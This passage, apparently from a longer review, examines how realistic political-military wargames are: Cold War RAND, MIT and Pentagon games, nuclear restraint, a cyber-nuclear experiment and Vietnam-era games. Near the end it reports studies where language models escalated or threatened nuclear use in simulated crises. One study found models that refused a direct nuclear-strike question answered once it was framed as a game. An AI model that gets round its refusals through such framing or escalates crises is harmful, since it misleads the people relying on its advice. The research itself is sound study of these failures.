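RAND later checked one set of games against events. Brown and Paxson (1975), in *A Retrospective Look at Some Strategy and Force Evaluation Games*, compared the American and Soviet forces that players had built in six games in 1962 with the forces the two countries actually built over the following ten years. Some of the differences came from changes in policy and technology that nobody had foreseen. Those games involved no role-playing, so they provide little evidence about ersatz people, but they show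 that today's newspapers can be a poor basis for the details of a forecast. Checking a crisis game in the same way is much harder, because the crises that Averch and Lavin's players fought over never took place.

Levine had a better case about hypotheses than it first appears. Poor role-playing doesn't make a hypothesis false, and a hypothesis can be worth testing wherever it came from. But researchers have limited time, and a biased game can lead them to study the wrong problems. Averch and Lavin concluded that coercing an opponent who plays tit for tat was a continuing problem that deserved more study. That opponent was their own Red team, whose players did not know how Soviet leaders thought and had persisted beyond any Soviet precedent. The problem might still have been worth studying as a precaution, but it would have been sensible to ask specialists first whether the Soviet Union was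 likely to behave that way.

Levine's remaining objection was that people would use the results as evidence even when they had no value as evidence. He wrote that if a result was worded so that a reader could take it for a confirmed policy conclusion, there was "a substantial chance" that somebody would. RAND's abstract of Averch and Lavin's *Dilemmas in the Politico-Military Conduct of Escalating Crises* (1965) is an example. The paper was based on hand-played games, yet the abstract reports as a finding that political and military agencies differ in responsibilities, perceptions and style, and that this makes actions inconsistent with decisions. It also states that political leaders often fail to adapt their policies to the limits of military command.

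Real governments may well have these troubles. But in the South Flank game, Blue's political section could not quickly get the military information it needed because the organisers had restricted contact between the sections. If the 1965 findings rest on games with the same restriction, they may reflect the games' rules as much as how governments behave. The abstract does not mention this possibility, though it appeared only a year after Averch and Lavin warned against drawing conclusions about crises from games alone.

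## Nuclear restraint in games, and whether experts play differently

RAND's three European games covered too few crises, with too few players, to show how often such games end in nuclear war. In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, Pauly (2018) used archival records to study 26 American political-military games held between 1958 and 1972. The opponent had nuclear weapons in some games but not in others, and only two games involved nuclear use.

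Nuclear weapons were used in two of the 26 games, or about 8%. The games were neither independent nor drawn at random from all possible crises, and even if they had been, the true rate could be anywhere from 1% to 25%. The two exceptions do show that games of this kind allowed nuclear use. If control teams had vetoed every launch, the lack of nuclear use in the other 24 games would be evidence only about the control teams, not the players.

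No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so the players' restraint matches history. But players can show restraint for reasons unrelated to how real leaders think.

### The reasons players gave

Governments rarely release records of how they considered using nuclear weapons, but records of games are easier to get. Pauly explains in an appendix to his article that secrecy rules covered technical facts in the files, such as what a weapon could do, rather than the players' decisions and discussions. Organisers also recorded the long debates after the games, in which players explained their choices.

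Pauly searched these records for five kinds of argument against using nuclear weapons. He adapted the method from the political scientist Nina Tannenwald, who had studied "taboo talk" among real decision-makers. Ludvik (2019), in *Article Review 120*, gives the counts in a review of the article:

| Argument against nuclear use | Games in which players made it |
|---|---|
| Deterrence: the enemy would retaliate or the war would escalate | 12 |
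| Practicality: nuclear weapons were militarily unnecessary or would not work | 9 |
| Reputation: nuclear use would damage the user's standing | 8 |
| Ethics: nuclear use would be wrong | 3 (elsewhere in the review, 2) |
| Precedent: nuclear use would set a bad example | 1 |

Players often made several of these arguments in the same game. Deterrence was the only argument in five games, and practicality was the only one in SIGMA I-64, a Pentagon game about Vietnam. Reputation, ethics and precedent never appeared alone so, as Ludvik points out, we cannot tell whether any of them would have been enough by itself to stop a launch.

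He also complains that the article says too little about the scenarios. Its appendix describes POLEX I, the earliest game in the set, only as a "Poland crisis". If the scenario resembled the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956, when NATO did not intervene, players had little reason to use nuclear weapons, and it isn't surprising that they didn't. A count of games without nuclear use means little unless we know how many gave players a serious reason to launch.

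The designers of a game called DETEX tried to make small tactical nuclear weapons as attractive and as safe to use as they could, but the players on the American side still did not see how nuclear bombing would deter further attacks. This is better evidence of restraint than a dozen games in which a Polish crisis stayed quiet, because the DETEX designers were encouraging nuclear use.

Ludvik found about a quarter of the coding decisions debatable. He thinks the DETEX remark is an argument from practicality, but Pauly coded it as ambiguous. In EPSILON 72, players said nuclear weapons had no real role in the limited fighting they faced, and also that nobody could promise using them would not lead to escalation. Pauly coded this as deterrence, though it also looks like practicality. Recoding such cases would change the ranking of the reasons but not how often players held back.

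### Where the restraint came from

Players may have held back from using nuclear weapons because they thought an American president would do the same, because they dreaded nuclear war themselves, or because they did not want to look reckless in front of colleagues.

The EPSILON 72 record partly supports the first explanation. Its players doubted that political leaders would be willing to use nuclear weapons even in a larger war, so they were thinking about the people they represented and not only about themselves. But they also reported that they "could not get anybody to stand up" and say that nuclear use would be safe and worthwhile. Perhaps nobody believed it, or someone did but did not want to say so in front of the others.

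Players in these games may well have feared embarrassment. *A Survey Study of the M.I.T. Political-Military Gaming Experience* (Barringer and Whaley, 1965) quotes a player who said that people were watching their peers cope "under strong competitive and professional pressure to perform well". Several other players suggested using games to evaluate candidates for policy jobs. Anyone who thought of a game as a job interview had a good reason to avoid a nuclear launch that he could not justify afterwards.

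This motive is only partly an artefact of the game, since real advisers also worry about what their colleagues think. But an American president can order a nuclear strike without anyone's agreement. A game that requires the team to agree may therefore be a good model of how advisers argue but a poor one of what an unusually bold president would do.

Players gave their reasons to the same colleagues, so those reasons cannot settle the matter. Someone who felt moral horror might well have talked about retaliation, which sounds more professional. John Emery made a similar suggestion about RAND's social scientists in *Moral Choices Without Moral Language*. Ludvik takes the scarcity of ethical arguments as a sign that few policymakers shared a taboo against nuclear weapons. That is plausible, but people who share a strong taboo may not need to mention it. A secret ballot before each decision would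 have helped, because a player who voted to launch and then argued for restraint would have revealed the group's influence.

Michaels (2024), in *Politically unthinkable?*, asks why nuclear use occurs in the scenarios behind deterrence strategies but not in practice, and argues that these scenarios leave out the political difficulty of crossing the nuclear threshold. An analyst can write a nuclear strike into a scenario without persuading anyone, whereas a player has to persuade a team. This need for persuasion may be the most realistic thing about the games.

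### The case for studying elites

Opinion research had cast doubt on whether ordinary Americans object to nuclear use on principle. But "the public does not make decisions about using nuclear weapons", as the Belfer Center noted in *The Elite Taboo Against Using Nuclear Weapons*, its notice for a talk by Pauly. Many players in the games he studied belonged to the small group that might make those decisions, including McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson. Pauly therefore argues that the games validly simulated how leaders and advisers would debate nuclear use.

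This argument also deals with one of the three explanations. If a student playing the national security adviser refuses to launch because of a personal dread of nuclear war, we learn only about the student. But Bundy held that job and would have taken any such dread into a real crisis, so his own preferences are part of the evidence and he hardly needs to adopt a role.

The argument applies only to American roles. An American official playing a Soviet leader may understand the role no better than a student does. MIT's players seem to have agreed. They rated gaming's usefulness for thirteen purposes on a scale from 0 to 6, and predicting how other countries would react to American policy tied for last, at 3.4. Training officials and teaching students came top, at 4.3.

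Pauly's best testimony that the games were realistic comes from John McNaughton, a Pentagon official who had taken part in games designed by Schelling. During the Cuban missile crisis, McNaughton remarked that "this crisis sure demonstrates how realistic Schelling's games are". He was in a good position to compare the two, but he was comparing the experience and did not say that players had made the same choices as Kennedy's advisers.

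"Elite" also covers a wide range of people. Barringer and Whaley surveyed a series of nine MIT games, which included POLEX I and DETEX, both in Pauly's set. Of the 148 senior participants, 95 worked mainly in research or teaching and 53 in policy or staff posts. Nine were students, and one came from the president's staff. A professor who specialises in the Soviet Union may play an American president well, but the professor's own aversion to nuclear weapons doesn't show how a president would act.

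Players in other games are even less representative of leaders. Anderson (2022), in *The Value of Nuclear Crisis Simulations*, notes that a colonel or someone more junior often plays a senior civilian leader in the Defense Department's strategic games.

### How involved the players were

Most of MIT's players cared about the outcome, which matters because a player who does not care loses nothing by being cautious or reckless. When asked how involved they had been, 50 of 77 (64.9%) chose "extreme" or "intense", 23 chose "moderate" or "fair", and four chose "low". The survey covered the MIT games but not the Pentagon games in Pauly's set.

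The centre that ran the games also ran the survey, and only 82 of the 148 participants responded. Barringer and Whaley showed that these 82 resembled the whole group in occupation, team and similar respects, but people who enjoyed the games may still have been more likely to reply. If none of the participants outside the 77 had been intensely involved, the true share would be 34%.

Players can also feel strongly involved in a game without thinking like the officials they play. When 76 players explained why they had felt involved, 27 mentioned an interest in the problem or its outcome, 21 mentioned competition between the teams, and 18 mentioned commitment to their assigned role.

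Another result from the same survey bears more directly on how realistically players act. About 32% of players said they had acted more aggressively in their roles than they would normally have expected to, and 13% said less aggressively. The percentages for risk-taking were almost the same. Davison had noticed the opposite at RAND, where hawks became cautious once they held office in the game. Both reports may be right, because Davison compared players' behavior in the game with their published opinions, while players in the MIT survey judged their own behavior.

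The aggression may have come from the roles or from the absence of real consequences. A third of the players felt bolder than usual, yet nuclear weapons hardly ever appeared, so whatever held the players back outweighed their added boldness.

### Officials and students

If the role produced the restraint, other people in the same role should have shown it too. Pauly compared his elite players with undergraduates who took part in similar games at Stanford University in the 1960s, and found the elites much more cautious.

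This fits the older contrast between RAND's mathematicians and its social scientists, and it is open to some of the same objections. The students played similar but not identical games, so differences in scenarios and control teams may explain part of the gap. A convincing test would have officials and students play the same scenario under the same rules at the same time.

If officials do play more cautiously than students, one possible reason is that they know more about what nuclear weapons do and how a president's advisers talk. The students would then have been trying to play the role and getting it wrong. Another possible reason is that officials are more cautious people, perhaps because reckless ones do not get promoted, in which case no briefing would make a student play like an official. An organiser could test the first explanation by giving half the students a week of instruction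 from former officials. If the taught students became as cautious as officials, knowledge would explain most of the gap.

Recruitment matters under both explanations. Organisers can correct a lack of knowledge before a game begins, but if temperament is the cause, they need people who have held the job, or at least people the same career would have selected.

### A crisis game with 580 players

Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, came closer to the controlled design that the Cold War games lacked. They tested whether the ability to hack an enemy's nuclear command system makes nuclear war more likely. Over several years, 580 people in 115 teams played their game in places including the US Naval War College, Sandia National Laboratories, Stanford, Norway and Argentina.

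Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of "Our State", which faced an equally strong nuclear power called "Other State". The members divided the roles among themselves, from head of state to intelligence adviser. In the first crisis, Other State stirred up an uprising in a disputed region and sent in security forces. In the second, it invaded Our State, mobilised its nuclear forces and considered using them first.

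For each crisis, the team wrote a plan that chose from sixteen actions and explained its aims, and each member then filled in a private survey. A team's choices in the first crisis did not affect the second. The game had no opposing team and no control team to judge the moves. This removed the goading and improvised rulings that had complicated RAND's games, but also the exchanges in which one side misreads the other.

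The designers randomly assigned teams to four groups. Teams in the first group had a cyber weapon that would probably stop Other State from launching its nuclear weapons. Teams in the second learned that Other State had such a weapon against them. In the third group both conditions applied, and in the fourth neither did.

| Our State has the cyber weapon | Our State is vulnerable to one | Put nuclear forces on alert, first crisis | Used nuclear weapons, second crisis |
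|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 38% | 11% |
| Yes | No | 41% | 21% |
| No | Yes | 28% | 0% |
| No | No | 28% | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first crisis, and 9% did in the second, all of which had the cyber weapon. If the groups were about equal in size, roughly nine teams launched, and the chance that all nine would have the weapon by luck is $0.5^9$, or about one in 500. The difference between 21% and 11% is about three teams and could easily be luck.

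In the game, vulnerable teams mostly became more careful because they doubted that their own nuclear weapons would work. Many strategists had expected a government that feared losing control of its nuclear weapons to be tempted to use them early. Teams with the cyber weapon were bolder, and often combined it with air strikes or special forces to destroy Other State's nuclear weapons. Some vulnerable teams did take the dangerous step of giving junior commanders the authority to launch or planning for automatic retaliation.

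The game is good evidence that circumstances change what people do in a role. The same people held the same roles in both crises, but the share of teams that put nuclear forces on alert rose from 33% in the first to 81% in the second. The game does not show whether experts play differently. The players ranged from students to a former head of state, 56% had at least fifteen years' experience, and 16% described themselves as nuclear experts, but Schneider and colleagues left a breakdown of the results by expertise to future research. They mention that some experts, students and ordinary citizens used the cyber weapon, but the groups could still have used it at very different rates.

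Players brought their own beliefs into the game in several ways. More than 30% of the teams without a cyber weapon included one in their plan for the second crisis, although a handout had told them that they had no access to Other State's command system. Some teams planned to repair their vulnerability, although the instructions said it was unclear how to do so. The briefing said that the players' government cared about the region, but American players found it hard to see why a state would fight for a region with no strategic value. They looked for a reason that made sense to Americans, and many plans stressed the importance of a port that only the background booklet mentioned.

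In a rare account of a team restraining one of its members, one player reported in the private survey being "overruled and impeached as head of executive" for wanting to use nuclear weapons. The team's plan would have recorded its restraint but not this disagreement. Schneider and colleagues concluded from such material that the nuclear taboo remained strong. Pauly's records, which contain many arguments about retaliation and usefulness, suggest that restraint was based more on calculation. The survey answers are consistent with both explanations, since a player who wanted to "avoid catastrophic losses and deaths" might have been thinking of the enemy's people or only of their own.

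### Language models in the experts' seats

Replacing a human player with a language model is an extreme case of changing who plays a role. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, all long since superseded.

The scenario was a confrontation in the Taiwan Strait between an American aircraft carrier group and many small vessels of China's maritime militia. Players acted as members of the US National Security Council, told by the president to protect American service members, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalating the crisis. They first recommended how the navy should respond and whether it should use a new AI-enabled weapon. Whatever they advised, the weapon then misfired and caused casualties among the militia, and the players had to respond again. The designers varied the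 weapon's accuracy, the crew's training and whether China wanted to escalate.

In the machine version, one model wrote the whole discussion among six imaginary players and then chose the team's actions. Each setup produced 80 simulated games.

| Players | Actions (of 21) with no significant difference from the experts in frequency | Aggressive in the second move after an aggressive first | Aggressive in the second move after a de-escalatory first |
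|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | – | 94% | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 | 16 | 98% | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 10 | 99% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 100% | 86% |

The models and the experts behaved in broadly similar ways. China's posture affected what the experts and all the models did, but the weapon's accuracy did not. They may differ more on individual actions than the results show, because 48 human teams are too few to reveal small differences. The models also differed from one another. GPT-3.5 was more likely than the later models to fire at Chinese vessels, and adding the president's priorities made it fire more often, even though one of those priorities was to avoid escalation.

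Lamparth and colleagues then varied the imaginary players' age, gender and profession. In one test, they described everyone on the team as a strict pacifist or everyone as an aggressive sociopath. None of these changes made a significant difference. The simulated players also gave short speeches and hardly disagreed, even when they were told to reach an agreement through discussion.

A real National Security Council full of pacifists would give different advice from one full of sociopaths. These models produced the same policy for both, so their consistency is not a sign that they played their roles well. They could not reproduce the effect of personality on policy, so running them thousands of times would not show how much a crisis depends on who is in the room.

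The human teams' results are some of the best evidence available on that point. Teams that chose aggressive actions in the first move nearly always did so again in the second, while teams that chose de-escalatory actions did so again about two-thirds of the time. The first move did not affect the situation in the second, so the persistence came from the teams. Their members may have had lasting hawkish or dovish views, or just wanted to be consistent. The models also showed some persistence, even though the personalities in their instructions made no difference, so factors other than temperament can produce it.

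Later experiments with newer models confirmed that the choice of model matters. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes a comparison of seven models across 400 international scenarios. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, escalated far more than Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Models were most aggressive when they played the United States.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), AI models played simulated nuclear crises. All of them made nuclear threats, but they differed greatly in how willing they were to use the weapons. All-out nuclear war was rare, and in two cases GPT-5.2 had chosen a lesser action that the game's random escalation turned into all-out war. No losing model made even a symbolic concession. Averch and Lavin's human Red teams had been just as unwilling to lose face.

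Such experiments led to headlines about "bloodthirsty" AI, and *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) responded with a critique of using language models in nuclear wargames. One problem is that small changes in presentation can affect how the models respond. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), whose full title advises asking in Japanese, put nine models in charge of a fictional country, gave each the same history of nine rounds and changed only the language of the prompt before the tenth. Several models, notably Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the question was presented as a move in an academic game.

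That game also rewarded launching. Only the model's country had nuclear weapons, and using them eliminated the opponent and ended the contest. A decision to launch under those rules is weak evidence of what the model would advise a government whose enemy could retaliate. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) covers a wider range of decisions, including arms control and whether a country should acquire nuclear weapons.

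### How much the role decides

Players given the same title and briefing can act differently. Students were less cautious than officials, human teams kept their own styles from one move to the next, and different AI models made different choices in the same role. Nobody knows how much human players' choices depend on who is playing, because the Stanford comparison was uncontrolled and the 580-player results are not broken down by expertise.

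Whether experts play differently probably depends on how much the game leaves open. The player traits that researchers measured made no significant difference in Armstrong's drug-company exercise or in the AI race experiment, but both games offered a few fixed options and pushed players hard in one direction. Free-form games let players decide what the problem is, what they want and what they can do, so their knowledge and temperament can affect play more.

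Designers of AI games therefore have to choose between strict and loose rules, and both have drawbacks. Strict rules can make a lawyer, a student and an engineer all play a chief executive in the same way, but this may be an effect of the rules and no evidence of how real chief executives would act. Loose rules test the role more fairly, but the result then depends on who was invited. Even if twenty teams of AI safety researchers slow down when they run a company, real executives might not.

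An AI development game could follow Pauly's approach by inviting real executives, whose personal ambitions would then count as evidence. This would work best with private votes, because executives might be as reluctant to race in front of rivals and officials as Cold War advisers were to launch nuclear weapons. An AI model is the natural expert to play the AI system. But a model that refuses a question when asked directly, and answers it when told it is part of a game, may not behave in the game as it would in use.

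## Officials as players and Americans as the enemy: Vietnam 1964 and Proud Prophet 1983

The Pentagon's SIGMA games of 1964 dealt with a war already under way, whereas RAND's games had used imaginary crises in Europe. Some players were officials helping to decide whether the United States should bomb North Vietnam, and within a year the governments of both countries had acted.

The Pentagon held ten SIGMA games on Southeast Asia between 1962 and 1967, according to the Hoover Institution's *To War or Not to War* (2024), a panel discussion among historians. The two 1964 games examined a theory held by Walt Rostow, the State Department's head of policy planning. Rostow thought North Vietnam would stop supporting the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents in South Vietnam, once American bombing threatened the North's new industry.

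### Two games about bombing North Vietnam

SIGMA I-64 ran from 6 to 9 April 1964, with three teams of about fifteen players, according to the archive entry for the Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report* (1964). Blue played the United States and South Vietnam, Red played North Vietnam and the Viet Cong, and Yellow played China. Harold Ford, a CIA officer who took part, later wrote in the agency's history *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers* that most of the players were lieutenant colonels to brigadier generals, or civilians of similar rank.

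Blue stepped up its attacks on the North. Red refused to back down and sent more troops into the South, where Blue's position kept getting worse. By the end, Blue could either widen the war and risk Chinese intervention, as in Korea, or de-escalate and lose credibility. General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force, was among the senior officials who came to critique the game on its last day. He furiously claimed that it was rigged, as Ford recalls in *The US Decision to Go Big in Vietnam*.

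The players in SIGMA II-64, held that September, were more senior. They included LeMay, McGeorge Bundy, the deputy defense secretary Cyrus Vance and General Earle Wheeler, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff. John McCone, the CIA's director, attended one session. According to a former assistant, he hated war games and went out of "innate snobbery", because the other senior officials would be there. This game ended in stalemate, and bombing again failed to bring victory closer. Robert Myers, a CIA participant, concluded that even five American divisions "would not materially change the situation".

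Accounts differ on who played Hanoi. Jacquelyn Schneider, who moderated the Hoover panel, thought John McNaughton, the Pentagon official responsible for Vietnam, had played Red in both games. She also named William Sullivan, who ran the government's Vietnam task force, as a Red player in April. Kempster (1985), in *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam*, reports that Wheeler led the North Vietnamese team. Both accounts could be right, since a team had about fifteen members. But it is unclear which game Kempster means, because he places it in late summer and calls Wheeler the Army's chief of staff, a post Wheeler had left by September. Every Red player named in either account was American.

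Schneider suggested that Red's players drew on RAND's interviews with about 145 Viet Cong prisoners and defectors, which described a cohesive and highly motivated enemy, but the dates make this doubtful. Mai Elliott, who wrote a history of RAND's work in Southeast Asia, told the same panel that RAND's researchers briefed McNaughton after the Tonkin Gulf clashes of August 1964. The briefing came too late for the April game and possibly for the September one.

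Red's players may simply have known what government analysts already thought. By 1 March 1964, a group of twelve officials under Robert Johnson of the State Department had studied Rostow's theory without a game. They wrote that bombing would probably not make Hanoi call off the war, and the April players later reached the same conclusion.

The control team also strongly influenced the result. Red could choose to fight on, but control decided how much damage the bombs did and whether North Vietnam could still move troops. In the September game, control told Blue that after air strikes on 2 April 1965, Hanoi showed no sign of halting its offensive and Viet Cong activity had immediately increased. Intelligence officers sat on the control team in the April game, and their agencies had doubted for some time that bombing would work. LeMay therefore had some grounds for suspicion, even if nobody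 rigged the game.

LeMay also had a point about what the players had tried. They had hardly tried his plan, so they did not refute it. Mark Moyar, a historian on the Hoover panel, said the SIGMA games mostly examined graduated pressure, in which bombing increases step by step, rather than the sudden heavy attack that the Joint Chiefs wanted. He thinks the nearest thing to a real test of heavy bombing came in 1972, when North Vietnam agreed to peace after an all-out campaign. Whether the bombing caused that agreement is disputed.

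### Predicting Hanoi and predicting Washington

The SIGMA games' forecasts about the enemy and about the players' own government seem to differ in accuracy, although the games were introduced at the Hoover event as almost clairvoyant.

| Event | In the games | In reality | Whose behaviour the players forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sustained American bombing begins | Early spring 1965 | 2 March 1965 | Washington's |
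| American Marines go to South Vietnam | 26 February 1965 | 8 March 1965 | Washington's |
| North Vietnam responds to bombing | Sends more troops south | Sent more troops south | Hanoi's |

The players' accuracy about the date of the bombing is not very impressive, because officials at a White House meeting on 7 September 1964 had already agreed that air attacks were inevitable and would probably have to begin early in the new year. Players who scheduled the bombing for early 1965 were following a plan that some of them had helped to make.

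The game did better at forecasting the Marines' arrival, and Ford presents this as confirmation of the game's realism. But luck could easily explain how close the game's date was, since the real decision followed a Viet Cong attack in February that no player could have known about. If the players knew only that troops might go in during the first half of 1965, a date picked at random from those 181 days would fall within ten days of 8 March about 12% of the time.

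Red's choice of Hanoi's response was a forecast on a question that divided informed people. In October 1964 the American intelligence agencies jointly predicted that North Vietnam would probably suspend its attacks for a while if gradual bombing began. The State Department's analysts dissented and expected more attacks, which is how Red had played it. Red and the analysts were right. North Vietnam sent its first complete division into the South after the American election in November, according to Moyar, and by late 1965 it was sending far more troops.

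This is good evidence that Red predicted Hanoi's choice, but weaker evidence that its players understood Hanoi. In RAND's European games, Red had persisted beyond any Soviet precedent. If American players tend to make any enemy stubborn, they will be right about Hanoi and wrong about Moscow without understanding either. A harder test would have been to predict when Hanoi would give way, as it did in 1954, when Ho Chi Minh accepted the partition of Vietnam under Soviet and Chinese pressure although his forces were close to winning. If a Red team had anticipated both that concession and the refusal to yield in 1965, that would be better evidence that its players understood Hanoi.

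### Players who went on to support the bombing

On 6 February 1965, Bundy and his aide Chester Cooper, with McNaughton's help, drafted a recommendation to strike North Vietnam. Bundy had played in SIGMA II-64, and McNaughton had apparently played on Hanoi's side in one or both games. The next day the Viet Cong killed eight Americans at Pleiku, and Bundy telephoned Washington to urge immediate retaliation.

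Some officials did not believe the games' results. According to the historian H. R. McMaster, Bundy thought they were too pessimistic. Schneider and Ganz (2024), in *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam*, report that LeMay, Bundy and the defense secretary Robert McNamara attacked the games as useless and biased. McNamara objected that the games put human emotions ahead of rational calculations of damage.

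But officials could also support bombing while believing it would fail. A month before helping to draft the recommendation, Cooper had come to think that bombing would not stop Hanoi's support for the Viet Cong. McNaughton argued in a 1964 memo that the United States could afford to lose in Vietnam if it had visibly tried, like a good doctor with an incurable patient. By that reasoning, bombing could be worthwhile even if it didn't change Hanoi's behavior. If Wheeler did play Hanoi as able to withstand gradual pressure, he could consistently conclude that the United States should hit harder.

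Schneider and Ganz found no evidence that the games' results went beyond McNamara to President Lyndon Johnson, though Robert Johnson believed the president had probably read them. Whether or not he had, the president had his own doubts about bombing. In December 1964 he cabled his ambassador in Saigon, "I have never felt that this war will be won from the air." Sustained bombing began about two months later.

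Any claim that players act realistically therefore has to specify which choices it covers. SIGMA's Blue players made roughly the moves that Washington later made, so their play forecast American conduct fairly well. But anyone who expected officials to act on the lesson people drew from the games would have wrongly predicted that they would not bomb.

The gap also complicates Pauly's argument for using elite players, which is that officials would bring the same preferences to a real crisis. Some did, such as Marshall Green, a State Department official who Schneider thinks played in 1964. He wrote in February 1965 that Hanoi was unlikely to give in to more bombing. But Bundy kept the view he had brought to the game, and the real decision involved factors that the players had mostly ignored. Ford and a CIA colleague complained after the April game that it had seriously underestimated the influence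 of Congress and public opinion. President Johnson was running for election that year, and that was his main concern.

The same caution applies to AI games. Company executives who say after a game that a race would be a disaster may mean it, but their companies may still race.

### Proud Prophet

In 1983, Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger took part in Proud Prophet, a classified nuclear war game that lasted at least a week at Fort McNair in Washington. *Nuclear War Games*, a blog post about William Langewiesche's account in the New York Times, describes how the war grew. The Soviet side attacked Germany with chemical and biological weapons. NATO answered with small nuclear weapons, on the theory that a limited strike would keep the war under control. The Soviet side escalated slightly, NATO replied, and the exchanges continued until London, Paris, Brussels and every major German and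 Polish city had been destroyed.

By then the game's death toll had passed that of the Second World War, and the players had become genuinely angry. Neither side would consider surrender, yet both had taken care to spare European Russia and the continental United States, although they had hit Alaska, Hawaii, Belarus and the Baltics.

The game shows that one group of players, some of them very senior, started with a limited strike and failed to stop. That is narrower than the lesson people usually draw from it, and that the blog post draws too, which is that nobody can keep a nuclear war limited. At 95% confidence, one such result would be compatible with escalation in as few as 5% of similar games. The players also kept one limit by sparing the two superpowers' heartlands, though this may not have been realistic. Britain and France had their own nuclear weapons, and it is hard to believe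 that their surviving commanders would have respected that limit after losing London and Paris.

Proud Prophet also began far more violently than most of the games Pauly studied, in which players rarely used nuclear weapons. It is unclear from the blog post whether the organisers wrote the chemical attack into the scenario or the Soviet team chose it. If it was the organisers, they took the first and largest step towards nuclear war themselves, whereas if it was the Soviet team, the attack shows what that team believed about Soviet leaders. The post also leaves out who commanded the Soviet side and which decisions were Weinberger's own. The Pentagon's record of the moves would be the place to check, because a narrative of the destruction cannot separate the players' choices from the organisers'.

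Weinberger's presence is valuable evidence about the American side because he held the real job. Anderson, who played the Secretary of Defense for part of a 2020 exercise, warns that no simulation can reproduce the pressure of a real crisis, but the anger at Fort McNair suggests that the players took the game seriously. This evidence covers only the American side. No Soviet official could have joined a classified American game, so the escalation depended on other people's ideas of how Moscow would respond.

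### Two ways to get an enemy wrong

A player who mirror-images the enemy asks what they would do in the enemy's position, but answers using their own values and assumptions instead of the enemy's.

Rostow's theory assumed that a government that had built expensive factories would not want to lose them, so a credible threat to bomb them should change its policy. Rostow wrote that Ho was "no longer a guerrilla fighter with nothing to lose". Robert Johnson's group replied that Hanoi wanted control of all Vietnam more than it wanted its factories. Another intelligence panel pointed out in November 1964 that most North Vietnamese lived in largely self-sufficient villages, so losing the factories would hardly affect their daily lives.

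Bundy's brother William, who handled East Asia at the State Department, went further in a 1964 memo. According to McMaster, he argued that Ho would behave like the "reasonable man" of English common law, a legal standard for how a sensible person acts. McNamara also hoped well into 1965 that if the United States limited its commitment in the South, Hanoi would limit its own. Moyar says McNamara began to agonise when he learned how many troops were coming from the North.

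The players who represented Hanoi in 1964 did not make this mistake. Playing Hanoi may have helped, because a Red player had to decide what North Vietnam wanted before choosing a move, while a planner in Washington could simply assume it. As early as 1962, a SIGMA Red team explained that "our objective was to win even though it might take years" and thought Blue was only trying not to lose. If role-play can make people notice such a difference in aims, it is useful even when the players know no more than the analysts.

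The opposite error is to make the enemy a caricature: a fanatic who cannot be deterred, a bluffer who always folds, or a mastermind behind every event. After Pleiku, Bundy assumed that the Viet Cong had timed the attack with the Soviet premier, who was visiting Hanoi. George Allen, a CIA analyst in Saigon, never met anyone else who believed this. A captured attacker said his group had rehearsed for a hundred days, and a hundred days earlier even Bundy had not known he would be in Vietnam. Ford lists another belief, common at the time, that China was directing the war and Hanoi was following.

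A player who corrects for mirror-imaging, having learned that the enemy does not think like an American, may overcorrect and decide that the enemy does not consider consequences at all. Players portraying China in AI games could make either mistake. One way to check is to ask the Red team, before the game, what would make it stop. A mirror-imaging team will probably list whatever would stop its own government, while a team playing a caricature may have no answer. A good answer needs evidence of when the real opponent has backed down as well as when it has refused to.

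### Mandel's comparison of experts and students

If portrayals depend on knowledge, experts should picture other countries differently from students. Mandel (1977), in *Political Gaming and Foreign Policy Making during Crises*, compared several kinds of game. He reviewed professional games at RAND and MIT and drew on two games he had run as an intern at the CIA, one about Iraq, Iran and the Kurds and the other about islands claimed by China and Vietnam. He then had Yale students hear a talk from one of the CIA players and play a version of the China–Vietnam game under stricter experimental controls.

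Mandel rated how teams perceived one another and compared the acting team's view with that of those observing it. He thought a game could improve decision-making by changing how officials normally work in a crisis, which he saw as the main source of poor decision-making. He thought a game could only reveal images of other countries, because they come from deep-seated beliefs. He concluded that games did improve decision-making and that the perceptions he observed modified some accepted ideas about how countries see each other in crises.

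At Yale, students with and without expertise produced similar results, and these resembled the results from RAND and MIT. Mandel inferred that valid conclusions may not always require professional players.

The similar results are encouraging for anyone recruiting players, but they do not show that either group portrayed China or Vietnam correctly. If games only reveal players' existing beliefs, the results may mean that American experts and American students believed similar things. They also do not contradict Pauly's finding that officials were more cautious than students, since two groups can have the same picture of an enemy and still take different risks.

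The CIA games suggest a way to study misperception. All the roles in them were foreign, so American government analysts played both "China" and "Vietnam". If those teams still misread each other, the cause would have to be something about the game or about being on opposite sides of a dispute, rather than national culture. An AI game could use the same design by drawing two rival company teams at random from one group of engineers.

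### An AI plays Russia

*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe 2026) describes a game that the National Security Institute at George Mason University ran in November 2025. Fifteen defence attachés and senior officers from twelve NATO countries played against an AI that acted as Russia. In the scenario, Russia had anchored a drilling platform, with a naval escort, in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard. The AI was OpenAI's ChatGPT 4.0, already an old model, with a structured prompt that contained instructions for making decisions.

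The prompt gave weights to Russian institutions, the largest to Putin's regime, and made the AI weigh its aims against a penalty for escalation. The penalty averaged the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home. A few weights changed with events, so that the defence ministry's, for instance, rose by 0.1 if NATO used force. An organiser checked the AI's moves for obvious errors but did not rewrite them.

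Over five turns the AI kept up pressure without starting open war. When Norway tried to board the platform, the AI sent armed coast guard ships, protested to the UN, banned exports of Arctic oil, staged media footage and ran deniable underwater operations. This divided the NATO players between those who wanted to stay assertive and those who feared a public relations defeat.

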